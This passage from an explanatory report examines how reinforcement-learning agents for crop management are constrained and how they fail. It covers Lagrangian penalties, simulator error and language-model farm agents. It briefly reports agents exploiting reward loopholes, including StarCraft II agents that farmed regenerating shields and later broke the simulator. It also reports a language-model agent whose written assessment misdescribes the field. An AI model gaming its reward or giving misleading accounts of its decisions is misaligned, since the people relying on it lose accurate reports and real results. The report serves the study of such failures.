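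### Writing a rule as a constraint

A constraint keeps a rule separate from the reward. The designer defines a cost $c_t$ for breaking the rule in week $t$ and a limit $d$ on the total, and training then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d.$$

For the timing rule, the cost could be 1 whenever the agent fertilises outside the permitted period. Setting $d$ to zero means the agent should never do so. A limit above zero applies to the average, so a policy can exceed the limit in some seasons if it stays below it in others.

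Most training algorithms can only maximise a single number. The Lagrangian method therefore combines the reward and the constraint into

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty per unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current penalty and updating the penalty:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

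The step size $\alpha$ controls how quickly the penalty changes. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the multiplier tends to rise while the policy breaks the limit and fall while it doesn't.

The nitrogen curve from earlier shows how this works. Without a constraint, the most profitable dose is 215 kg. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 180 kg. The penalty starts at zero, so the first policy is 35 kg over the limit. With a step size of 0.01, the penalty becomes €0.35 per kilogram, and the best dose falls to 203 kg. The next update raises the penalty to €0.58 and lowers the dose to 195 kg. After ten updates, the dose is within 1 kg of the limit, and the penalty is close to its final value of €1.02, which is the profit the farm would gain if the regulator allowed one more kilogram.

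A fixed penalty of €1.02 would lead to the same dose, but the designer would have to know the figure in advance. The fixed penalty would also stop working when conditions changed. If the price of grain doubled, an agent retrained with it would apply 215 kg again. With the Lagrangian method, retraining would raise the penalty to about €3.03 and keep the dose at 180 kg.

Fixed penalties are common because they need only a line of code. In an example from *Reward Wrappers*, part of WOFOSTGym's documentation by Intelligent Reliable Autonomous Systems, the reward is the grain's weight minus a fixed penalty for each unit of fertiliser or water. *NDRL*, on cotton, uses a steeper penalty, giving one of its two agents −5,370 points if the season's irrigation reaches 537 mm or its nitrogen reaches 250 kg per hectare.

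The third option is to forbid an action outright. If the field has already received its full allowance, the software removes every dose except zero from the list of choices. There is no penalty to tune, and the agent can't trade a violation for extra yield. *NDRL* restricts timing in a similar way by letting its agents choose amounts for only 12 fixed dates.

A ban also remains in force after training, whereas the Lagrangian method only shapes the policy while it is learning. On the farm, nothing stops the finished policy from breaking the limit in conditions it handles badly. The method is also guaranteed to converge to the best permitted policy only in the limit of infinite data, according to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026).

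Baja and colleagues chose the Lagrangian method partly because they worry that hard-coded rules reduce exploration and keep the agent from learning why an action is poor. This concern is reasonable when the best policy lies close to the limit, but it seems less important for fertilising ripe wheat, which the agent never needs to try.

### What the adaptive penalty gains in a greenhouse

In *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared an adaptive penalty with a fixed one. Their agent controls heating, ventilation and carbon dioxide for a simulated winter lettuce crop over 40 days. They measure violations by how far, and for how long, the indoor climate leaves its permitted ranges, such as 10 to 20°C for temperature, and set a limit of 0.7 on the total.

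| Controller | Profit (€/m²) | Climate violations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 3.78 | 0.858 |
| Adaptive penalty | 3.54 | 0.695 |
| Adaptive penalty, new network and time of day | 3.89 | 0.698 |

According to the abstract, the full method reduced violations by 19% and raised profit by 3%. In the middle row of the table, the constraint alone achieved the whole reduction in violations but lowered profit by 6%. Profit recovered when Liu and colleagues gave the agent a different kind of neural network and added the time of day to its inputs. Those changes might also have helped the fixed-penalty controller, but the table doesn't include a version of that controller with them. The 3% gain is also smaller than the variation between runs.

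The constraint worked as intended, but with a trade-off. A heavier fixed penalty might have reached the same balance, but the adaptive version lets a grower set the permitted amount of violation directly instead of guessing which penalty will produce it. However, the average is so close to 0.7 that some individual runs must have exceeded it.

For open fields, *Resource-Constrained and Time-Aware Reinforcement Learning Framework for Sustainable Fertilization Strategies* (Alkaff, Basuhail and colleagues, 2025) combines a Lagrangian limit on nitrogen with a built-in preference for doing nothing and information about timing. Compared with expert practice, the agent used 32% less nitrogen and harvested 7.93% less grain. It produced 30.8 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen, which implies about 22.7 kg for the expert plan. The agent therefore lost about 5.6 kg of grain for each kilogram of nitrogen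 it saved. That matches the break-even ratio at the example prices, so the farmer would earn about the same under either plan.

### What worked at Lelystad

Besides the rule on timing, Baja and colleagues limited applications to four per season, in line with what farmers typically do. In the 2020 season, which they plot in detail, the efficiency agent and the relative-yield agent kept to both rules, spaced their doses through the season, and no longer applied the late dose.

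The limit on the number of applications seems to have been less reliable for the profit agent. Four doses of at most 80 kg add up to at most 320 kg, but the confidence interval for that agent's median total runs from 240 to 350 kg, so in some seasons it must have fertilised at least five times. A software counter that blocked a fifth dose would have prevented this.

These rules are easy to learn because the agent observes the crop's stage and how many applications it has made, so it can tell whether its next action would break them. If a fifth dose is penalized, the penalty is immediate and its cause is obvious.

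### What went wrong with the range constraints

The relative-yield, leaching and profit agents also had constraints on nitrogen use efficiency (NUE) and nitrogen surplus, following Turchetta and colleagues' advice to limit environmental indicators directly. These constraints failed, since all three agents had a median surplus outside the desired range.

Baja and colleagues trained an extra neural network to predict each policy's future violations. The algorithm compares these predictions with the actual violations to work out which doses caused them. The predictions for NUE and surplus were poor, even though the network had full access to data on nitrogen entering and leaving the field. Without good predictions, the penalty gives the agent little useful information about which dose to change. Baja and colleagues conclude that composite measures like these are hard to constrain, and that putting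 them in the reward gives a stronger signal.

There are reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. The article prints the two costs as

$$C_3 = \mathbb{I}(0.5 \le \text{NUE} \le 0.9), \qquad C_4 = \mathbb{I}(0 \le S \le 40),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, they charge the agent for being inside the desired range. An agent that obeyed them would avoid good results, and a surplus outside the range is exactly what the second formula would encourage. It is also what a correct constraint would allow if it had no effect, so the results can't show which version the agents trained on. The training code is public as WUR-AI's *NUE_PCSE-Gym*, and anyone who wants to draw on this result should check the constraint functions there first. No correction to the article seems to have appeared.

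Even with the formulas corrected, a limit of zero violations may be impossible to meet. In 2020, extreme rain at flowering reduced the nitrogen in the grain to about 140 kg. The efficiency agent had already applied 190 kg, so with seed and deposition its surplus was about 70 kg. No later decision could have removed that nitrogen from the field. An agent could prepare for such years by always applying less, but this would deplete the soil's nitrogen in ordinary years.

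When the limit is zero and measured violations can't be negative, the multiplier's update can raise the penalty but never lower it. If every policy breaks the rule in some seasons, the penalty keeps growing and can eventually outweigh the reward. A limit that allowed violations in, say, one season out of ten would let the multiplier settle. It would also be closer to what a regulator could reasonably expect of a farmer who can't foresee the weather.

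### Penalties and hard limits in WOFOSTGym

The experiments in WOFOSTGym also suggest that limits on doses are easier to meet than limits on their consequences. In one test, Solow and colleagues rewarded agents for yield and penalised them heavily for exceeding 80 kg per hectare of fertiliser or 40 cm of water. They compared the agents with a simple rule that applied nitrogen and water until it reached the same limits. The rule never broke the limits, but the trained agents earned a higher average reward, apparently because they had learned to use the same allowance at better times.

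Another test penalised the agent 10,000 points each time nutrients ran off a potato field. In the simulator, runoff occurs when fertiliser has built up on the soil surface and rain or irrigation follows. Solow and colleagues trained four versions of the agent, with and without information on the day's rainfall and on the fertiliser lying on the surface. The agent with both did best at avoiding runoff, but even it caused some days of runoff over 15 test seasons, understandably, since an agent that sees today's rain still can't be sure about tomorrow's. A larger penalty might have made it more careful, but could also have taught it to stop fertilising.

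Solow and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn limits by imitation. They trained an expert agent to grow barley with no more than 20 kg per hectare of fertiliser and 20 cm of water, then used 100 seasons of its decisions to train agents with three imitation methods. In the table, a violation is a day on which the agent applied more after reaching a limit.

| Agent | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Violations per season |
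|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4,376 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4,598 | 16.8 | 0.33 |
| GAIL | 2,647 | 8.9 | 0.67 |
| AIRL | 2,975 | 28.9 | 4.53 |

Behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action in each situation, came closest. GAIL and AIRL, which imitate the expert less directly, both lost a lot of yield. All three committed some violations, although the expert had committed none. The demonstrations contain only permitted actions, so they don't show the imitator where the limits are. A developer who trains a new agent from a compliant one should therefore apply the limits to the new agent too.

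### Whether the patching ever ends

One objection to closing loopholes is that agents will find a new one each time. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned points for damaging enemy units and their shields. Some enemies' shields regenerate, so the agents learned to let them recover and then attack again instead of finishing the battle. After the researchers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

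The wheat rules could have similar side effects. An agent that can't fertilise after flowering might adjust its NUE in the last permitted week, when the crop can still use some of the nitrogen but less than in spring. An agent limited to four applications might make each one larger, so a heavy rainfall could wash away more nitrate. The published results don't show either problem, but a designer would need to check for both.

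Physical limits are easier to check than composite scores. A farmer can confirm from the spreader's records that nobody fertilised after flowering. To confirm that the nitrogen surplus stayed below 40 kg, somebody has to measure the nitrogen in the grain, and by then the season is over. If software blocks forbidden doses, a programmer can also verify the rule by reading a few lines of code, without understanding the agent's neural network.

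Physical limits also reduce the number of schedules that could exploit a loophole. Suppose the season has 40 weeks, 30 of them between emergence and flowering. With nine possible doses each week, there are about $10^{38}$ fertiliser schedules. If the agent can fertilise at most four times, and only within those 30 weeks, about 114 million remain. WOFOSTGym simulates a season of maize in about a third of a second. At that speed, a hundred processors could run every permitted schedule through one year's weather in less than five days, and an agronomist could check the highest-scoring ones for anything absurd.

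Such a search would find loopholes only in the schedules and weather it covered, and somebody would still have to recognise them. A penalty for departing from ordinary practice could help with loopholes nobody has thought of. For example, it could discourage an agent from fertilising ripe wheat without a specific rule against it, because farmers don't do that. But actions that every rule permits can also cause harm. The efficiency agent could not apply a late dose, yet its NUE still rose into the soil-mining range in some years.

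## When the simulator is wrong: policies that profit from model error

The crop model computes every quantity in an agent's reward, including the yield, the nitrogen in the grain and the nitrate lost. A designer can therefore choose the right formula, close every loophole in it and still train the agent on wrong numbers. The search for a high score favours plans that the simulator overrates, just as it favours plans that had lucky weather.

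### The best-looking of twenty plans

Suppose that twenty fertiliser plans would all yield exactly 9 tonnes per hectare on the real farm. The simulated yield of each plan is off by a separate random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 tonnes. The highest of twenty draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking plan has an expected simulated yield of

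$$9 + 1.87 \times 0.5 \approx 9.93.$$

A farmer who adopts this plan harvests 9 tonnes, 0.93 less than the simulation predicted. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. Anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average.

A stronger search widens the gap between simulated and real yield. The simulator overestimates the best-looking of 1,000 such plans by 1.62 tonnes and the best-looking of a million by 2.43 tonnes, while the real yield is still 9 tonnes. In practice, the gap grows more slowly because similar plans have similar errors. But an agent that trains for 3 million steps still searches much harder than an agronomist who compares twenty plans, and its reward can keep rising after the real harvest stops improving.

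Averaging over more seasons doesn't correct errors in the model, though it removes most of the effect of chance weather. If the model overestimates how well wheat takes up late nitrogen, it does so in every season.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for robots. They treat the unknown real system as one draw from a range of possible simulators. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average return over the whole range, and $\hat{J}_n(\pi)$ its average over $n$ simulators sampled for training. Then

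$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\pi} \hat{J}_n(\pi)\right] \ge \max_{\pi} J(\pi).$$

On average, the winning policy's score on the sample is at least as high as the best return that any policy can really achieve. This is because the truly best policy is always among the candidates, so the winner must score at least as well as that policy on the sample. Muratore and colleagues call the difference between the winning score and the best achievable return the simulation optimization bias, and warn that a policy that exploits modelling errors can damage a real robot.

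### Larger errors far from ordinary practice

Modellers fit a crop model's parameters to field trials, which mostly test doses and dates a farmer might plausibly choose. Outside that range, the model extrapolates. The trained policy has to extrapolate too, because a farm has too many possible states for an agent to encounter them all in training, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey.

Suppose ten of the twenty plans are close to ordinary practice and have a typical error of 0.2 tonnes, while the other ten are unusual and have a typical error of 1 tonne. All twenty would still yield 9 tonnes. The plan with the highest simulated yield is an unusual one about 99 times in 100, and its simulated yield is on average about 1.5 tonnes too high. The search favours unusual plans only because the model is less reliable for them.

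In an extreme case, the Florida agent with free nitrogen applied 19,920 kg of nitrogen per hectare, equivalent to nearly 6 kg of ammonium nitrate on every square metre. That would almost certainly kill real maize, but the simulated crop yielded a normal 10.9 tonnes. The profit agent at Lelystad was less extreme, but in 20 of its 39 test years the total nitrogen supply was at least 300 kg per hectare, compared with about 240 kg under standard practice. This makes its simulated yields less trustworthy.

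### What crop models leave out

Khosravi, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *AgGym* that standard crop models such as EPIC, DSSAT and APSIM typically don't account for insect pests and diseases. They cite an estimate that outbreaks destroy 10–30% of crop yields worldwide each year, which would be 0.9 to 2.7 tonnes of a 9-tonne wheat crop. Some studies, such as the Mali simulations described earlier, also leave out weeds.

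Few crop models simulate lodging, in which wind and rain flatten a crop that has grown too tall or too heavy for its stems. Models also often omit whether machinery can get onto the field. The rules at Lelystad restrict the crop stage and the number of applications but not the state of the ground, so the agent can fertilise in a week when the soil is too wet for a tractor. Models also tend to handle extreme weather crudely, especially flooding and hail, yet floods cut Iowa's maize production by almost half in 1993, according to *Learning-based agricultural management in partially observable environments subject to climate variability* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024).

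Leaving a loss out of the simulator does the most harm when the loss depends on what the agent does. On the example nitrogen curve, the most profitable dose is 215 kg. If pests destroyed 20% of every harvest, whatever the dose, the most profitable dose would fall only to 207 kg. Suppose instead that the share of the harvest lost rises by 0.1 percentage points for every kilogram of nitrogen above 150 kg, because lush crops fall over and catch diseases more easily. The loss at 215 kg is then only 6.5%, but the most profitable dose falls to about 157 kg. An agent trained without this effect would apply about 58 kg too much and earn about €55 less per hectare than it could.

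AgGym is an attempt to fill part of the gap. It takes the yield that a crop model predicts for a healthy crop, divides the field into small areas, and simulates how an infestation spreads from one to the next. The final yield loss depends on when the infection starts, how long it lasts and how severe it is. An agent can then learn where and when to spray. Khosravi and colleagues compared the simulated yields with real data, but they had to simplify a good deal. For example, wind and terrain don't affect how the infection spreads within the field in the simulation.

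### How large the measured errors are

Even for healthy crops, simulated yields are often wrong by a tonne or more per hectare. *A Model-Based Estimate of Regional Wheat Yield Gaps and Water Use Efficiency* tests two wheat models against harvests at 148 sites in China. *Key soil attributes and land-management dataset for Australian agroecosystems* compares two detailed models with a simpler one based mainly on the water available in the season. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

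| Place | Model | Yield error (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| China | CERES-Wheat | 1.03 |
| China | WheatGrow | 0.97 |
| Australia | APSIM | 1.93 |
| Australia | CERES-EGC | 1.96 |
| Australia | Simple water-based model | 1.74 |

The simple model had the smallest error in Australia, so more biological detail doesn't guarantee a better prediction.

Crop models also predict different yields for the same site. *Can Crop Models Identify Critical Gaps in Genetics, Environment, and Management Interactions?* reviews a comparison of 23 maize models at sites in France, the United States, Brazil and Tanzania. When modellers had little local information, the middle half of the predictions spanned a range 2 to 4 tonnes per hectare wide. With full information, the range was still about 1 tonne per hectare.

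Coarse maps of soil and climate add further error. *Impact of Spatial Soil and Climate Input Data Aggregation* finds that such maps changed simulated average regional yields by at most 3.1% in the median model, but by up to 42.7% in a few models. Errors in single years were larger and partly cancelled out over time, which doesn't help an agent that fertilises one field this spring.

These figures suggest that 0.5 tonnes was a generous assumption for the twenty plans, but they compare sites and years, whereas an agent compares plans on one field. An error that raises every plan's yield equally doesn't affect the agent's choice. APSIM's Australian error, for example, included a constant bias of 1.16 tonnes, and removing it would reduce the typical error from 1.93 to about 1.54 tonnes. A fertilising agent needs a model that correctly predicts the extra grain from another 40 kg of nitrogen, and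 testing that requires field trials with several doses side by side.

### A different soil and a sudden storm

Baja and colleagues trained their efficiency agent on one soil profile, a medium-textured silt loam, then tested it on a fine clay and a coarse sand without retraining. The table gives medians per hectare. Demeter is again the plan made with knowledge of the season's weather.

| Soil | Policy | Nitrogen applied (kg) | Yield (t) | Surplus (kg) | Nitrogen loss (kg) | Profit (€) |
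|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Efficiency agent | 190 | 9.88 | 25 | 0.4 | 1,490 |
| Fine | Standard practice | 220 | 10.04 | 46 | 0.8 | 1,530 |
| Fine | Demeter | 212 | 10.01 | 40 | 0.4 | 1,530 |
| Coarse | Efficiency agent | 190 | 7.73 | 55 | 96 | 1,190 |
| Coarse | Standard practice | 220 | 8.54 | 78 | 101 | 1,300 |
| Coarse | Demeter | 181 | 8.57 | 40 | 59 | 1,310 |

On fine soil, the agent did nearly as well as the fixed schedule used in standard practice, while using less fertiliser. On coarse soil, its surplus rose to 55 kg, above its 40 kg limit, and its yield fell to 7.7 tonnes. The fixed schedule left a larger surplus there, but it produced 0.8 tonnes more grain and earned €110 more.

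The difficulty of farming coarse soil explains only part of the result. Demeter used 9 kg less nitrogen than the agent, yet harvested 0.84 tonnes more grain and lost 36 kg less nitrogen, so the difference must come largely from timing. The agent also applied a median total of 190 kg of nitrogen on every soil, while Demeter's median varied from 181 to 212 kg. The agent could observe soil moisture and nitrate, but it trained on a single soil, which did little to teach it how sand and clay differ.

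The same thing could happen on a real farm if the soil map is wrong or part of the field is sandier than the rest. But Baja and colleagues used WOFOST for both training and testing, so their experiment measures the effect of a known change of soil, but not how far the simulated soils differ from real ones.

Another weakness was that the agent's weather data covered only the past week. In 2020, it had already applied 190 kg of nitrogen when extreme rain fell at flowering. With advance knowledge of the storm, it could have applied about 160 kg and kept the surplus within 40 kg. Baja and colleagues suggest adding forecasts or a memory of earlier weeks, though they accept that extreme events are very hard to predict. A forecast of a few days would also come too late for nitrogen applied a month before.

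Wang and colleagues trained an agent on simulated maize in Iowa, giving it a sequence of recent observations instead of only the latest one. It learned better fertiliser policies than agents without memory. A fixed policy still worked under small changes in climate, but extreme conditions, such as Iowa's 1983 heatwave and 1988 drought, required retraining. This is hard to do in practice because farmers would need to know that a drought was coming before they could retrain the agent for it.

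### Information a farmer doesn't have

A simulator can also be unrealistic in giving the agent information that no farmer has. The Lelystad agent receives twenty numbers each week, and several are difficult or expensive to measure, including soil nitrate and ammonium, grain nitrogen and the nitrogen lost. Baja and colleagues say that a farm couldn't supply all twenty at every step.

*Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* addresses this problem for maize. Its agents normally use 28 variables from DSSAT, but a farmer could realistically know only twelve of them, including the weather, growth stage, leaf area and soil moisture. Agents trained directly on those twelve applied nothing, so the researchers trained in two steps. They first trained an expert agent on all 28 variables and recorded its action in each situation. They then trained a second network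 to predict the expert's dose from the twelve variables alone, and rounded its output to the nearest permitted dose.

In Florida the imitator earned $1,408 per hectare, compared with $1,425 for the expert and $984 for standard advice. When the expert was an agent also penalised for leaching, the imitator matched it exactly. In Zaragoza, Spain, the imitators did slightly better than their experts.

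The test of this apparently almost complete solution was easy, because each site used the weather of a single year, 1982 in Florida and 1995 in Zaragoza. If the weather is the same every season, an imitator can copy the expert's schedule from the date alone. In varied weather, two fields may look identical to the farmer but contain different amounts of nitrate. If the expert applies nothing to one and 80 kg to the other, a network trained to minimise its average squared error will apply about 40 kg to each, which is wrong for both.

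The Florida imitator was also tested with measurement errors added to its observations. Errors of 0.05 in soil water content lowered its average profit by only $3, whereas temperature errors of 2°C lowered it to $1,136 and made it vary widely between runs. With errors in five variables at once, its profit averaged $1,185, still well above the profit from following standard advice. The policy seems to depend much more on temperature than on soil moisture, which is useful when deciding which sensors to buy.

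### Calibrating to local data

The most direct guard is to make the simulator more accurate. Calibration adjusts a model's parameters until its results match local measurements. In the comparison of maize models, calibration reduced the spread from 2–4 tonnes to about 1 tonne.

Calibration can bring smaller improvements when a model already fits fairly well. Solow and colleagues used an automated search to calibrate a model of grapevine growth stages, with 6 to 15 years of observations for each variety. Across ten varieties, the combined error for bud break, flowering and the start of ripening fell 10%, from 17.3 to 15.6 days. Predictions of bud break improved most, while those of ripening became slightly worse. Solow and colleagues still advise caution in transferring policies from their simulator to real farms.

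A good fit to past harvests can also hide errors that cancel out under ordinary management. If a model overstates both how much nitrogen the soil releases and how much leaches, its predicted yields may be right at 200 kg of fertiliser and wrong at 100 kg. A designer should therefore calibrate the model on trials with several doses, then limit the agent to the range of doses those trials covered.

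### Training across many simulators

No calibration is perfect, so designers can also train the agent on many versions of the simulator, a method called domain randomisation. Each episode starts with randomly drawn weather, soil or model parameters. A policy that exploits an error in one version gains little if most of the others don't have that error.

Muratore and colleagues estimate an upper bound on how far a policy falls short of the best one, and show that this estimate shrinks on average as the number of sampled simulators grows. Their algorithm keeps adding simulators until the estimate is small enough. It trained one controller to balance a ball on a plate and another to balance a pole on a cart, and both worked on the real laboratory equipment without further training. The engineers could test a controller within minutes, but a wheat grower can't test a policy that quickly.

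*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the loss from this kind of training grows more slowly than the length of the task, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. This is less reassuring for a wheat season, which has only about 40 weekly decisions. The guarantee also assumes that the real system is one of the simulators in the set. That assumption fails for a farm with pests if the model has none, because varying the model's parameters doesn't add them.

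The Lelystad experiments may be only weak evidence for randomisation. Baja and colleagues varied the weather and the starting nitrogen during training but kept the soil texture fixed. The agent then coped with unusual starting nitrogen but failed on coarse soil, as we would expect if randomisation helped. But the fixed standard schedule also coped with different starting nitrogen, and Demeter's dose barely changed, because much of the early nitrogen leached anyway. The agent may have succeeded because starting nitrogen hardly mattered. A better test would train a second agent on many soils and compare the two on sand.

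Other farm studies mostly vary the weather. *A Comparative Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crop Production Management* (Balderas, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared two training algorithms, PPO and DQN, under random weather because earlier DQN studies had not used it. PPO did better when the agent controlled only fertiliser or only irrigation, and DQN did better when it controlled both. *Deep reinforcement learning for irrigation scheduling using high-dimensional sensor feedback* (2023) trained its agent in APSIM on weather from 1981 to 2010, then tested it on weather from 2011 to 2020, where it beat a conventional irrigation rule. This is good evidence that the policy works in new weather, but any error in APSIM was present in both periods.

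Designers can also add errors to the observations during training. *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* trains a maize agent on 800 episodes without errors, then gradually introduces them. When temperature and rainfall readings were wrong, this agent kept 94.4% of its performance, compared with 80.0% for a standard one. The idea is sensible, but the figures need checking. For example, the paper describes three failed runs out of five as a failure rate of 23%.

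Randomisation also has drawbacks. A single policy for every soil may not work well on any of them unless the agent can tell which soil it is on. If the designer varies the parameters too widely, the agent also has to learn to handle conditions that no real farm has.

### Scoring on several crop models

Different crop models make partly different mistakes, so a plan that scores well in all of them is less likely to do so because of an error in one. According to *Lessons from climate modeling on the design and use of ensembles*, many studies have found that the average or median of several crop models agrees well with observed yields. In one study that considered several outputs together, the average and the median both beat the best single model. This advantage can disappear if the models share a bias.

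It may be better to choose policies by a cautious value, such as the lowest score any model gives them. The table applies this to the twenty equal plans, using three models that each have a typical error of 0.5 tonnes. It shows the expected overstatement of the winning plan's yield, in tonnes per hectare.

| Score used to choose the plan | Independent errors | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
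| One model | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Average of three models | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Lowest of three models | 0.24 | 0.52 |

Using the lowest score also favours plans on which the models agree, which are more likely to be close to ordinary practice. The drawback is that the agent may reject an unusual plan that really is better.

Combining crop models doesn't correct the errors they share, which is a serious limitation. EPIC, DSSAT and APSIM, for example, all typically omit pests and diseases. The evidence in favour of combining models also comes from predicting yields, which is easier than training a policy because training steers the agent toward plans that all the models overrate. Running several models also slows training. It takes less computation to train in one model and replay the finished policy in another, as researchers have done with agents based on language models.

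### Learning from farm records

Baja and colleagues also propose training on records from real farms, either from the start or to refine a policy already trained in a simulator. They expect this to leave virtually no gap between training and reality, because the recorded yields are real, but they haven't tested it.

Training on farm records would avoid the crop model's errors but introduce other problems. Three hundred farms would produce 3,000 wheat seasons in ten years, while the Lelystad agent trained on more than 57,000. Farmers may also give more nitrogen to their best fields, which makes nitrogen look more effective than it is. And if nobody in the records applied less than 150 kg, the agent has to extrapolate to 100 kg and can overrate untested doses, as it would in a faulty simulator. The penalty for departing from ordinary practice is therefore useful here too.

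Baja and colleagues plan to work on a digital twin, a simulator that updates its estimates throughout the season using measurements from a particular field. If the real crop has less leaf area than the simulated one, the twin lowers its estimate before the agent chooses the next dose. This could reveal the effects of a disease that the model doesn't include, although the twin might represent them as a nitrogen shortage and lead the agent to apply more fertiliser.

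## Agents that are told the farm's objective in words

Training fixes the goal of nearly every policy described so far. The network at Lelystad takes in twenty numbers and returns one of nine doses, and none of those numbers describes the farm's objective. If a water authority began charging for leached nitrate next spring, the network would keep choosing doses that suited its old reward until somebody retrained it. It would also fail if the farm stopped measuring ammonium, because it needs exactly twenty inputs.

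A language model can receive its goal as text. *AgriManager* builds farming agents this way by training Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, with reinforcement learning in the crop simulators WOFOST, DSSAT and Cycles. Before each decision, the software writes a new prompt containing the objective, the current observations and the permitted actions, and the model answers with one of those actions. A farmer or adviser can change the objective by editing one block of the prompt.

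In one example, a model manages a potato crop on day 140 of the season. The objective in its prompt is profit instead of raw yield, and the prompt includes the scoring formula, which subtracts 2.25 kg of tubers for each kilogram of potassium applied. The field has 27 kg of tubers per hectare so far and almost no potassium left in the soil. The model writes a short assessment and applies 40 kg of potassium. That choice seems reasonable, but in the assessment the model describes 27 kg as a high weight that suggests strong yield potential, although according to the prompt good seasons end with thousands of kilograms. A farmer who relied on the explanation to check the agent could be misled even when the action was right.

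The prompt in the example gives the objective only partly in words, because it also contains the formula that the simulator uses for scoring. These experiments therefore test whether a model can work towards a stated formula, not whether it can work out what a farmer means by "look after my soil".

### Four objectives and what they omit

The main test of changing objectives uses simulated maize in WOFOST. Let $Y$ be the final grain weight, $Y_{\text{ref}}$ a reference yield for that site and season, and $y = Y/Y_{\text{ref}}$. $N$, $P$ and $K$ are the nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium applied in kilograms per hectare, and $W$ is the irrigation in millimetres. With $h(z) = \max(0,z)^2$, three of the objectives are

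$$R_{\text{yield}} = y,$$

$$R_{\text{profit}} = \frac{Y - 3.5N - 5.5P - 2.25K - 0.05W}{Y_{\text{ref}}},$$

$$R_{\text{water}} = y - 0.10\,\frac{W}{500} - 4h(0.80 - y) - 2h\!\left(\frac{W}{500} - 1\right).$$

The fourth, nutrient stewardship, has a similar penalty for low yield. It also penalises applying too much of any nutrient and ending the season with soil nutrients outside a target range.

The yield objective has all the gaps described earlier. The profit objective is better, and its nitrogen price of 3.5 kg of grain is close to the 2020 figure of about 4 for Dutch wheat. But it charges almost nothing for water. It deducts 15 kg of grain for a season with 300 mm of irrigation, whereas Wang and colleagues' reward would deduct the equivalent of 3,000 kg. The formula also omits pollution and the cost of driving the spreader, and it stops at harvest, so it doesn't penalize soil mining.

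The water objective mostly rewards yield. An untreated field produces about 5% of the reference yield and scores about −2.2. Raising the yield to 80% of the reference adds 3 points, while cutting irrigation from 500 mm to nothing adds 0.1. With a reference yield of 8,500 kg, which the researchers use in another test, the penalty for each millimetre of irrigation is equivalent to losing 1.7 kg of grain, still far below Wang and colleagues' 10 kg.

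Nutrient stewardship comes closest to the farm's real objective because it penalises both depleted and overloaded soil. But it doesn't count leaching directly. Nitrate that washes out before harvest is no longer in the soil when the simulator checks the target range.

### Trained on yield, then asked for profit

The researchers trained one set of agents on yield alone and another on a mixture of yield, profit and water. They then tested both sets on those three objectives and on nutrient stewardship, which neither set had trained on. They trained each kind of agent three times from different random seeds, and each test covered 128 combinations of place and year.

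The table gives average scores. Applying nothing scores 0, and a cautious rule-based schedule scores 1. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Objective in the prompt | Untrained, with reasoning | Trained on yield, with reasoning | Trained on the mixture, with reasoning | Trained on yield, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Profit | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
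| Water | 5.1 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Nutrients | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

With reasoning, the agents trained on yield beat the untrained model on every objective and in every run. Compared with training on yield alone, training on the mixture raised the average score by 0.67 for profit and by 0.55 each for water and nutrients, but lowered it by 0.17 for yield. These differences are modest relative to scores of 3.9 to 6.2. On this evidence, an agent trained on a proxy can still do well when someone later gives it a different objective. That is encouraging for a farm whose prices and rules change every year.

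The scores make the agents look somewhat better than they are. The rule-based schedule reaches only about a quarter of the reference yield, so a score of 4 doesn't mean four times a good farmer's result. On the yield test, the software couldn't interpret the untrained model's answers in 15% of its decisions and counted each of those as doing nothing, so some of the improvement on that test may come from learning the answer format. In raw terms, training on yield alone produced about 12% less simulated profit than training on the mixture, mostly because of one poor run out of three.

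The transfer may also have a simpler explanation. All four objectives reward a good harvest, and untreated maize in this simulator yields little. An agent could therefore improve on all four by learning to grow maize, even if it ignored the stated objective. The last column of the table supports this explanation, because agents trained on yield without reasoning also beat the untrained model on every objective. On water, they did better than the yield-trained agents that reasoned.

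Reasoning helped the yield-trained agents most when the objective was profit, as one would expect if they were using the stated costs. This is some evidence that they do follow the written objective. But the researchers report no test in which the prompt gave the wrong objective or none. If an agent scored just as well on profit when its prompt asked for yield, the written objective would have no effect on that score.

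### Settling for an empty field

Reasoning made a much bigger difference when the training reward included costs. In a separate experiment on potatoes in ordinary weather, agents trained on profit with reasoning earned the equivalent of 8.55 tonnes per hectare. Agents trained on profit without reasoning earned 0.10 tonnes, the same as if they had applied nothing.

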